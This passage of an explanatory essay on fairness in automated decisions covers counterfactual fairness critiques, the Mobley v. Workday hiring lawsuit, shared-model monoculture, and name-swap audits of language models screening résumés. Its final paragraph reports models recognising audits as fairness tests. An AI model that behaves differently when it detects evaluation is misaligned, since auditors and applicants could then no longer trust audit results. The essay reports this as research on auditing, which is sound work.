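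They also argue the converse. They take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the background variable. The output is independent of the trait, as a background variable should be, so a predictor that repeats it is counterfactually fair. On the law school data, they report that two simple methods of rescaling each group's results were fairer, faster and more accurate than the three methods from the 2017 paper.

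Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause. In his counterexample, each person has two possible scores, one for each group they might have belonged to. A school ranks applicants within their own group and admits the same share of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. If everyone in the disadvantaged group loses exactly six points, a person's rank is the same in either group and the rule is counterfactually fair. But if disadvantage affects people differently, someone near the top of one group might have been in the middle of the other, so the rule can fail counterfactual fairness. Data cannot show how closely the two scores are related, because we never observe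 both for the same person.

The first theorem also covers fewer cases than it appears to. Silva notes that a counterfactually fair predictor may use facts that came before the protected trait, or effects of the trait that a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness allows. If those facts differ between groups, selection rates can differ too. He adds that the comparison of methods was flawed, partly because Rosenblatt and Witter replaced one of the original methods with a model that merely leaves out the protected traits.

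Silva is right about the logic, but the practical point still holds in the simplest models, which people most often use as examples. If everyone in a group loses the same number of points and nothing else differs, choosing by *K* admits exactly the same people as taking an equal top share of each group. Anyone who objects to equal selection rates in that case will also object to the causal rule. The causal model does give a reason for equal rates, which critics can then dispute.

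### Better outcomes without the constraint

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate a college choosing among 100,000 applicants under causal fairness criteria. One group of applicants has had fewer educational opportunities and is less prepared on average. The decision-makers all want more graduates and a more diverse student body, but they disagree about how much weight to give diversity. For each criterion tested, including counterfactual fairness, the researchers find another policy that admits the same number of students and produces both more graduates and more diversity. They prove that, under mild conditions, this happens for almost every possible distribution of applicants.

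In the simulation, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit people by lottery. Some applicant has the highest chance of admission, *q*. The criterion requires her chance to equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. None of them has a chance above *q*, so the average can only be *q* if they all have a chance of *q*. If she could have had any of the possible scores in the other group, everyone in that group must have a chance of *q*. The same reasoning, applied from that group back to hers, shows that everyone in her group must too. If the college also records applicants' ages, and race has no effect on age, the college may choose people by age, but it still can't use their test scores.

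The result depends on uncertainty about what someone would have scored. If race changes everyone's score by the same amount, as in the invented example, the college can satisfy the criterion with cutoffs six points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant effects are rare, and they are probably right, because people's experiences of disadvantage vary widely.

Silva distinguishes predictions from decisions and regards counterfactual fairness as a constraint on predictions, such as an applicant's expected first-year grade. A school can then combine the predictions with other aims when it decides whom to admit, for example by reserving places for students from a particular background. This restores some of the freedom that Nilforoshan and colleagues say the school loses. But applicants care about the decision, which may then depend on race in ways the criterion was meant to prevent.

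The policies that do better in the simulation are harder to adopt than they sound, because the best ones set a separate cutoff for each group, chosen for its effect on graduation and diversity. The comparison also counts only those two outcomes. Someone who thinks an unfair procedure wrongs an applicant, whatever its effects, could accept somewhat worse outcomes to avoid such a procedure, but could hardly accept a lottery that ignores everything applicants have achieved.

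Silva considers a related worry, that admitting an applicant does not help her if continuing disadvantage makes her likely to fail. He answers that schools assume the applicant must bear most of the burden of failure, and that this could change. A university could make it easy to transfer to a more suitable programme, and a government or charity could cover part of a loan applicant's risk. These proposals would help, but they apply after the decision, so they do not justify using the criterion to make it.

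### Can race vary on its own?

Counterfactual fairness assumes that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if someone's race had been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) gives the strict form of the question, in which a person's race changes and nothing else does. Sociologists and philosophers have argued for years about whether such a change can even be imagined.

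Causal graphs assume that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, which researchers could alter without disturbing the others. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this assumption fails for social categories, using religion as an example. Someone might draw arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the Pope's authority and to attendance at Sunday Mass. The graph would then imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while Catholicism stayed the same in every other respect. But these beliefs and practices are part of what makes the religion Catholicism, not effects of a separate thing called "Catholic". Removing them would change the religion itself, just as a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom no longer behaves as water.

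Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex and race. In the Berkeley graph, sex causes people to choose different departments. But they think the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society, and part of why sex discrimination is worse than arbitrary treatment based on, say, shoe size. So they would deny that a university can set aside women's choice of department as separate from their sex. They want researchers to describe what makes up a social category before debating how to treat its members fairly.

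In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann argues that the debate about whether anyone can change a person's race in practice has been framed wrongly, and the objection does not depend on that practical limit. The objection also leaves room for discrimination tests. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* accepts that such tests are possible but argues that they depend on a theory of what race is and a view of what treatment is fair, and that researchers rarely defend either.

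Naftali Weinberger, a philosopher of science, replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) that experiments on discrimination change a signal for race without changing race itself. In a 2004 study, for example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar CVs under names associated with Black or white Americans and compared callback rates. Such a study doesn't require anyone to imagine how a candidate's life would have gone if they had been of another race. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal for race depends partly on social facts and moral questions, and says his account is compatible with the view that race is a social construct.

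This is a convincing defence of the experiments, but it gives much less support to counterfactual fairness. Weinberger remarks that someone investigating why a candidate was turned down for a job is presumably not asking whether the candidate would have got it after living a whole life as a person of another race. The law school model is used to answer a question very close to that one, because it follows the effects of race through years of schooling to the LSAT score. A test that changed only the signal would keep the score at 60, like the shortcut that gave the wrong answers earlier.

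Kusner and colleagues reply that a change of race is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible separately even if nobody could make them all at once. A law school could apply this idea by putting the specific causes in the graph, such as the funding of an applicant's school or the money her family had for test coaching. It could then correct for those causes directly, without needing to know what an applicant's score would have been "as a white person". This approach would also help white applicants from poorly funded schools. But it would miss any effect of race that nobody had measured, and the law school would still have to decide which disadvantages to correct, which is a question for theories of equality of opportunity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses criteria that do not rely on the usual imagined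 interventions, and finds on the law school data that they can have different implications for which model to use.

### Different graphs for the same data

People who agree that race can be a cause may still disagree about how much it causes. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not show which set is right.

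In the invented example, the school sees that the disadvantaged group scores six points lower on average. The first model attributes all six points to group membership. A second model attributes two points to group membership and the other four to an average *K* that is 0.4 lower, perhaps because the groups tend to live in regions with different schools. Both models predict the same scores. But under the second, the applicant from the disadvantaged group has a *K* of (60 − 50 + 2)/10, or 1.2, so a cutoff of 1.5 now excludes her. Whether regional differences count as an effect of race depends on history and on how the modeller draws the graph, and more test scores would not settle it.

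The data can also mislead a modeller because it includes only people who applied. Silva discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic about a disability that halves the time someone can study. People who apply to law school despite it are likely to be exceptional. Suppose the disability lowers scores by six points, but disabled applicants' average knowledge, *K*, is 0.6 higher than other applicants'. Both groups then have the same average score. A modeller who assumes they have equal knowledge will find no effect of disability, and disabled applicants will get no credit for what they overcame.

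Silva answers that counterfactual fairness can recognise such applicants. If the disability never raises anyone's score, a disabled applicant who matches another applicant's score would have scored at least as high without the disability. A predictor that rewards both actual and counterfactual scores will therefore rank her at least as high as the other applicant. This is correct, but it allows a tie, which is what the mistaken model produces. To do better than a tie, the school needs to know how much the disability lowers scores, and it has to learn this from some source other than its own applicants.

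When several causal graphs are plausible, Kusner and colleagues point to a method that makes predictions approximately fair under all of them. The school then doesn't have to risk picking the wrong one, but the method doesn't protect it if the correct graph is missing from the set it considered.

### Methods that need less causal knowledge

Much recent work tries to reduce what the modeller has to know. Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim's causal fairness analysis (2024) requires users only to sort the variables into a few types. Besides the protected trait and the outcome, these are mediators, which the trait affects, and confounders, which are correlated with the trait and also influence the outcome. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) explains how the framework then divides a disparity into a direct effect of the trait, an indirect effect through the mediators and a "spurious"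 effect through the confounders. The first two correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact in American law, while the framework treats the spurious part as legally acceptable. In the invented example, an analyst who classed region as a confounder would put four of the six points in this acceptable part. The framework therefore makes the graph easier to draw, but users must still decide how to class variables such as region, which is the most disputed choice.

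FairPFN does not require the user to supply a causal graph. Robertson and colleagues generated about 1.5 million artificial causal systems, each with a protected trait that has two values. For each system, they produced a biased data set and a fair version of the outcome, made by cutting the trait's outgoing connections. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data. The user gives the trained model a new data set and specifies which column is the protected trait, and the model makes predictions with the trait's effects removed. The researchers report strong results on artificial and real data.

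This helps a school that does not know how to draw a graph. It also prevents an organisation from using a mistaken graph to make a biased model look fair, a danger that Robertson and colleagues describe. But the network has no more information about an applicant's counterfactual score than anyone else does. When two explanations fit the data equally well, its answer depends on which kinds of system were common in its training. An applicant would find an assumption built into that training harder to challenge than an arrow in a graph.

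Other methods check a finished model. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, compare the model's prediction for a person with one based only on facts that the protected trait does not affect. In their example, a married man has a 60% chance of getting a loan. To test whether he would have the same chance if divorced, they keep his sex, test score and degree but drop his income and work experience, which marriage may have influenced. The chance is still 60%, so the model passes. The user needs only a list of what the trait affects, not equations. For race in the law school data, however, that list would include both LSAT score and GPA, and nothing useful would be left.

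Popoola and Sheppard look for a real person in the other group with similar finances and the same recorded outcome, and check whether a lending model relies on the same factors for both. They don't claim this person is a true counterfactual. The method can expose a lender that judges men by their credit scores and women by their job histories. But it would match the two law school applicants because both scored 60, which is the comparison that counterfactual fairness was designed to correct.

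It is unclear whether any organisation uses counterfactual fairness to make real decisions. Kusner, Robertson and their colleagues tested their methods on existing or simulated data. Robertson and colleagues cite a 2022 review which argues that the difficulty of finding the right causal model limits practical use. An American law school would also face a legal obstacle, because it would have to use each applicant's race to estimate *K*, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

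## Workday and the same screening software at many employers

An applicant rejected by one law school can apply to another, which may judge the same record differently. That second chance makes imperfect selection rules easier to accept, but it helps less when many organisations use the same software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, job applicants are suing Workday, which supplies recruiting software to thousands of employers. Nobody has proved that Workday's tools discriminate. The court has so far ruled mainly on which claims can go ahead and who can join them.

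### A hundred rejections

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the original allegations. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. One job matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. For another, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He argues that software could infer his race from his college and his age from his graduation year, 1995.

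Judge Rita Lin compared this record to 100 similar applicants all failing at a single employer. At that stage she had to accept Mobley's factual allegations and decide only whether they made his claims plausible.

A record like Mobley's would be rare if rejections were a matter of luck. The plaintiffs, citing testimony from a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had this chance independently, roughly one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. Such runs must be much more common in practice, because someone who is a weak candidate for one job is often a weak candidate for the next.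 Mobley's record would also look the same if a shared model had marked him down for a reason unrelated to race, age or health.

### A vendor as the employers' agent

Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it finds candidates for employers. But the statutes on race, age and disability all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

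Not every vendor is an agent on this view. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects those over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet program took no part in the choice. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does more than apply the employer's criteria, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others.

Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer. A vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing this. Because the employers have no discriminatory intent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the law did not reach the vendor. This is a strong argument for covering vendors, but the hypothetical vendor discriminates deliberately, and Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had done so. She wrote that even if Workday knew of a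 disparity, that would not show it intended one. The three-step test from the Duke Power litigation applies to the surviving claims, which allege disparate impact.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the agency theory against the objection that an agent must be under someone's control. An employer usually cannot inspect a vendor's model, so the vendor looks more like an independent contractor. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can switch off a feature, override a result or cancel the contract. This fits the legal definition but is in tension with one of Lin's reasons for holding vendors liable, that customers allegedly did not tightly control Workday's tools. The theory therefore works only if employers have enough control to make Workday their agent, but not so much that suing Workday would be redundant.

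### One policy at many employers

Mobley then asked to bring the age claim as a collective action, which other people with the same complaint can choose to join. They must be "similarly situated", which is hard to show for people who applied for different jobs at different companies. Lin granted the request in May 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). She held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a "unified policy", namely Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The applicants' claims all raise the question of whether that system disadvantages people over 40, even if employers weigh its output differently.

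The order covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin said that someone with a "low" result could count as having been denied a recommendation, but left the parties to work out the cutoff. She later extended the order to two more features, Spotlight and Fetch, from a company Workday acquired in 2024.

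Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might be invited to sue. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. Applicants also did not have to show they would have got the job. For an order to stop the practice, it was enough that they had to compete on unequal terms and would apply through Workday again, though claims for money might require more.

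The ruling was preliminary, and its only direct effect was to let the plaintiffs notify others. It also left a difficulty in the plaintiffs' case unresolved. They allege that some tools learn from each employer's existing workforce and favour similar people. If so, the software may apply a different rule at each company, because the employers would use the same method with different models. Lin deferred the question of whether the system works in a unified way to a later stage.

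### The case in 2026

Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law allows only employees, not applicants, to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts outside California had read it that way. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March, according to HR Dive (2026). The EEOC's longstanding view that applicants can bring these claims persuaded her, although courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately because an early appeal would not bring the case materially closer to its end. A higher court could still reverse her, which would end the age claims of everyone who was only an applicant.

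On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, including claims by people who live outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under state law, Workday would be liable for its own conduct even if its customers were not. California's law could therefore protect applicants across the country, which matters more now that federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability.

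Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the plaintiffs lost a dispute over Workday's bias-testing data in June, when the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it. Workday told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. That may be true, but the plaintiffs cannot check it against the test data and have to build their own evidence.

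In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Unlike a collective action, a class action generally includes everyone covered by its definition unless they opt out. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The company says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of those who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causes.

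Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from rejections alone. But most applications fail at any employer, so applicants could report rejections from both groups even if the rates of rejection differed. Settling the question would require comparing how often older and younger applicants advance with and without the feature. In December 2026, both requests were awaiting a hearing on 9 March 2027.

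### The arithmetic of sharing a model

Suppose that each of ten employers rejects a particular applicant with probability one half. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If they all use the same model with the same threshold, a single score decides all ten applications, and the chance that all ten reject her is one half. In the table, the employers that don't share the model decide independently.

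| Employers sharing the model | Chance that all ten reject her |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 |
| 2 | 1 in 512 |
| 5 | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 |

She can expect five interviews on average in every row, so an auditor who looked only at each employer's selection rate would see no change. But the distribution of interviews does change. When ten employers share the same software, she gets either ten interviews or none, and for someone out of work the first interview matters far more than the tenth.

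The risk also grows slowly until most employers share the model. Fewer than one in five employers in the Workday declarations had enabled a disputed feature, which is close to the second row. If that is typical, these features alone could hardly shut anyone out of the job market. The features could still be unlawful, because disparate impact does not require exclusion everywhere.

### When an arbitrary rule becomes objectionable

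Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman do not think an arbitrary rule is wrong in itself, but they object to one that shuts people out everywhere. If one company's model marks down two-column CVs for no good reason, the people it rejects can apply elsewhere, and a private employer does not generally owe applicants a sensible rule. If every employer uses the model, those applicants lose a whole range of opportunities, and nothing about them justifies so large a loss.

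This complaint differs from a discrimination claim like Mobley's. Applicants with two-column résumés are not a protected group, so they would have no such claim even if no employer ever interviewed them.

One objection is that human recruiters never made independent decisions either. Employers have long favoured the same universities and distrusted the same gaps in a CV, and when racial discrimination was legal, a Black applicant could be refused by almost every employer in town. The figure of one in 1,000 therefore makes hiring without a shared model look better than it is. This is a good reason to compare shared models with real recruiters, but it doesn't excuse the models, because exclusion by shared prejudice was also a serious wrong.

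Another objection is that employers still have jobs to fill. An applicant who receives ten offers can accept only one, so the other nine employers must go further down the list. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled this in 2024 for a large market and found that a shared algorithm matches more applicants to their first choice of employer and makes the number of applications someone can send matter less. But in their model, under ordinary assumptions about errors, employers end up with less suitable people overall. The objection also applies only to applicants near the top or middle of the ranking. Someone whom the algorithm wrongly places at the bottom stays there however many offers others turn down.

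The argument's reliance on arbitrariness is harder to defend. Delivery companies all reject people who can't drive, and nobody thinks this is unfair. But many rules fall somewhere between sensible and completely arbitrary. A gap in employment might predict slightly worse performance on average, which gives one employer a reason to use it but surely doesn't justify keeping someone out of work for years. If that exclusion is also wrong, the size of the loss matters as well as the quality of the reason, and a rule used by every employer needs a better justification than the same rule used by one.

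It is also unclear who must act. Each employer can truthfully say that it rejected the applicant for only one job. The vendor can better see the whole pattern, which is a moral reason to hold it responsible, separate from the legal argument that it acts as the employers' agent.

### Do separate models reject the same people?

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can hurt employers too. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same candidates, and each can rank them with its own staff or with a common algorithm. Sometimes the algorithm is accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used their own staff. A second independent ranking can correct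 mistakes in the first, and the firms lose this benefit when they share an algorithm.

Suppose the staff at each of two firms overlook a good candidate 30% of the time, and an algorithm overlooks her 20% of the time. Each firm is less likely to overlook her if it uses the algorithm. But the chance that both firms overlook her rises from 9% with independent staffs to 20% with a shared algorithm.

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Creel, tested whether sharing only some components has a similar effect. They compared how often every model failed the same person with how often this would happen if the models' errors were independent. Models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. When developers adapted the same large pretrained model to different tasks, the results were mixed and depended on how they adapted it.

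In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they found people whom every available system misclassified, and improvements in a single system rarely helped them. These people have no alternative system that classifies them correctly, but the shared failures aren't necessarily arbitrary. Some are to be expected, since a blurred photograph is hard for any system.

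In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues studied whether different language models make the same errors, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. An employer therefore can't assume that software from a different vendor will assess applicants independently. The models in the study are now old, but if more accurate models still make more similar errors, newer ones may be more alike.

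These studies give good reason to think that separate models can act partly like a single model. But none of them followed real applicants from one employer to the next, so they can't show how many people this keeps out of work.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

In 2024 Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson argued that organisations that use machine learning to allocate scarce opportunities should often add some randomness to their decisions. Predictions are uncertain, and people who narrowly miss a threshold may have nearly as good a claim as those just above it. A lottery gives some weight to that claim and prevents one model from deciding every application.

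Suppose ten employers use the same model, and each interviews the 100 highest scorers among the same 1,000 applicants. Of those 100, 60 would do well in the job. Now suppose each employer independently drops ten of the 100 at random and replaces them with ten people drawn at random from the next 100 on the list, half of whom would do well. The expected number of suitable interviewees at each employer falls from 60 to 59. Someone in the second hundred, who previously had no chance of an interview anywhere, now has a 10% chance at each employer and a 65% chance of at least one interview.

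A wider lottery yields fewer suitable interviewees and gives each entrant a smaller chance of an interview. If the employers draw the ten names from all 900 rejected applicants, of whom 20% would do well, the expected number of suitable interviewees falls to 56. Each rejected applicant has only an 11% chance of an interview with at least one of the ten employers. A lottery therefore works best for people whose scores are near the threshold, and hardly helps someone whom the model has wrongly scored far below it.

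The vendor must also make an independent draw for each customer, or the same people will win or lose everywhere. A lottery gives up the consistency that made a uniform rule attractive, since two people with identical records can get different results. Dwork and colleagues' condition for individual fairness allows this because it compares applicants' chances, not their results. But an applicant who loses a place to someone with a lower score may not be satisfied with having had a fair chance.

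A lottery does not fix discrimination, either. If a model wrongly lowers the scores of older applicants, the lottery gives some of them another chance, but the model still scores them too low. An employer that knows of such an error should correct it.

### Disability and the duty to make exceptions

American law sometimes requires employers to treat people with disabilities differently. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, employers must make reasonable accommodations for qualified applicants and employees unless this would cause undue hardship. An applicant who can't use a mouse, for example, may be entitled to take a computer test in another form. Refusing such a change is discrimination under the Act, even if the employer treats everyone else the same way.

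The Supreme Court considered how far this duty overrides neutral rules in *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002). Robert Barnett injured his back handling cargo and moved to a mailroom job, which more senior employees could then claim under the airline's seniority rules. The airline argued that the ADA did not entitle him to an exception from a rule that applied to everyone. The Court rejected that general claim, because accommodating a disabled person means treating them differently. But it held that an exception to an established seniority system would ordinarily be unreasonable, since other employees rely on it.

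The disability claims against Workday allege disparate impact, not a refusal to accommodate, but they show why accommodation is difficult when software screens applicants. Mobley alleges that many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test on which people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse. An employer could offer these applicants another way to show the same ability, but to ask for it, they have to know what the test measures and how the result will count.

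Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, has survived cancer and has asthma. In March 2026 Lin dismissed her disability claim because it did not explain how the tools disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. Hughes then alleged that the tools could use career interruptions, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment as proxies for ill health. In June Lin let the amended claim proceed because she found that the new allegations were within the scope of the changes she had permitted. She did not decide whether they were true. HR Dive reports that Workday says it does not train its tools to use or identify disability, but that would not rule out the use of proxies.

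Hughes's allegation resembles the case of the two job applicants with identical gaps, one of whom had been in treatment for cancer. Asking for the reason on the application form conflicts with another part of the ADA, which generally forbids employers to ask about disabilities before making a job offer. An employer can instead stop counting gaps against anyone. This uniform rule protects people who have been ill without making them disclose their illness, but it also helps the applicant who walked out of two jobs. If gaps do predict something about how people will do the job, the employer loses that information about every applicant.

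The other possibility is to let applicants ask for a person to review their application. This keeps the information but puts the burden on people who may not know that software has scored them, and who may reasonably fear that asking will count against them. Someone in Mobley's position would also have to ask 100 employers separately. A vendor could let applicants ask once and pass the request to every employer that uses its software, provided it recorded only what each applicant needed and not why.

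## Testing language models by swapping names

Many employers now use large language models to screen applicants. Such a model processes a résumé as text, so any word in it, including the applicant's name, can affect the result. Auditors test for this by giving a model the same résumé under two names associated with different races or sexes and comparing the results.

Economists have long tested employers the same way. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

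The test checks formal equality directly, without requiring anyone to know which applicants would do the job well. It sets a much weaker standard than counterfactual fairness because it leaves the applicant's schooling and career unchanged.

### Counting the pairs that differ

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. For each candidate, the model answered yes or no to a phone interview. A pair affects the measured gap only if its two candidates get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The difference, 510, is 2.12% of all pairs, about the same as the gap among human employers.

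None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points, and most of the later models favoured women. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of the models.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
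| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment efforts first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but only one of the models they studied dates from 2023, and they did not test whether alignment caused the changes. A preference for Black applicants is still disparate treatment, since Title VII protects any group, "minority or majority".

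Many decisions can change even when the average gap is small. Even the most consistent of the later models gave different answers in 547 pairs (2.3%), though some of this may be random variation. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports a similar pattern with Indian surnames, some of them associated with castes and tribes that the constitution protects. Surnames had no significant effect overall across four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But one model scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and other scores differed in the opposite direction. The researchers picked out these examples afterwards, so the examples don't show how common such differences are. Still, an applicant who loses 23 points because of her surname has a complaint, even if another applicant gains as much.

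### Adding the details of a real job

Most name tests use short, artificial prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined whether the results hold when the prompt looks more like an employer's. In a simple setting, telling the models not to discriminate removed nearly all racial and gender bias. When the prompt kept those instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

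When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason step by step first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference to the bias.

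Removing names does not solve the problem. Some models favoured applicants whose résumés mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over applicants whose résumés mentioned a similar group at Georgetown or Emory. Derek Mobley suspects that software inferred his race from his Morehouse degree and rejected him. These models could infer his race in the same way, but would have favoured him for it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which the prose of de-identified résumés still revealed demographic identity across nine models.

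A model's explanation does not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either trait.

They had more success editing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction *u*, of length 1, that carries information about race. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*, the edit replaces each vector *v* with

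*v′ = v − (v · u − b)u*

Suppose texts about one group average 3 along this direction and texts about the other average 1. The edit sets every text's value along the direction to 2 and does not change the rest of the vector. Together with a similar edit for gender, it reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1. Editing the vector requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial model over the internet usually lacks.

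### Why the studies disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups, about two of which would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none was significant.

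This is good evidence that obvious name bias has become small in these models. But the prompts were minimal and left out the company details that brought the bias back in 2025. The results also don't rule out small penalties in the lending and triage rankings.

Results also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Every model's estimates were higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8% on average, although most of the models in the interview study favoured women. A company could therefore find no bias against women in its interviews and still offer them lower salaries.

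But the male and female versions differed in more than their names. A man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". In another experiment, on 300 résumés, the researchers changed the wording and the identity details separately. Words associated with men raised the estimate for all four models tested, so part of the apparent gender gap was a response to the descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate for three of the four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but for only one when they played a senior expert.

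The order of the candidates can matter as much as their names. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured there. In contrast, all four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. An audit that always puts the White name first couldn't separate the effect of race from the effect of order.

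A model may also detect that it is being tested. When four candidates differed only in their names, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study ranked them equal every time. When asked what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show that the models had a concealed preference. When the candidates' qualifications varied too, the models' responses mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time, so auditors learn more from this version.

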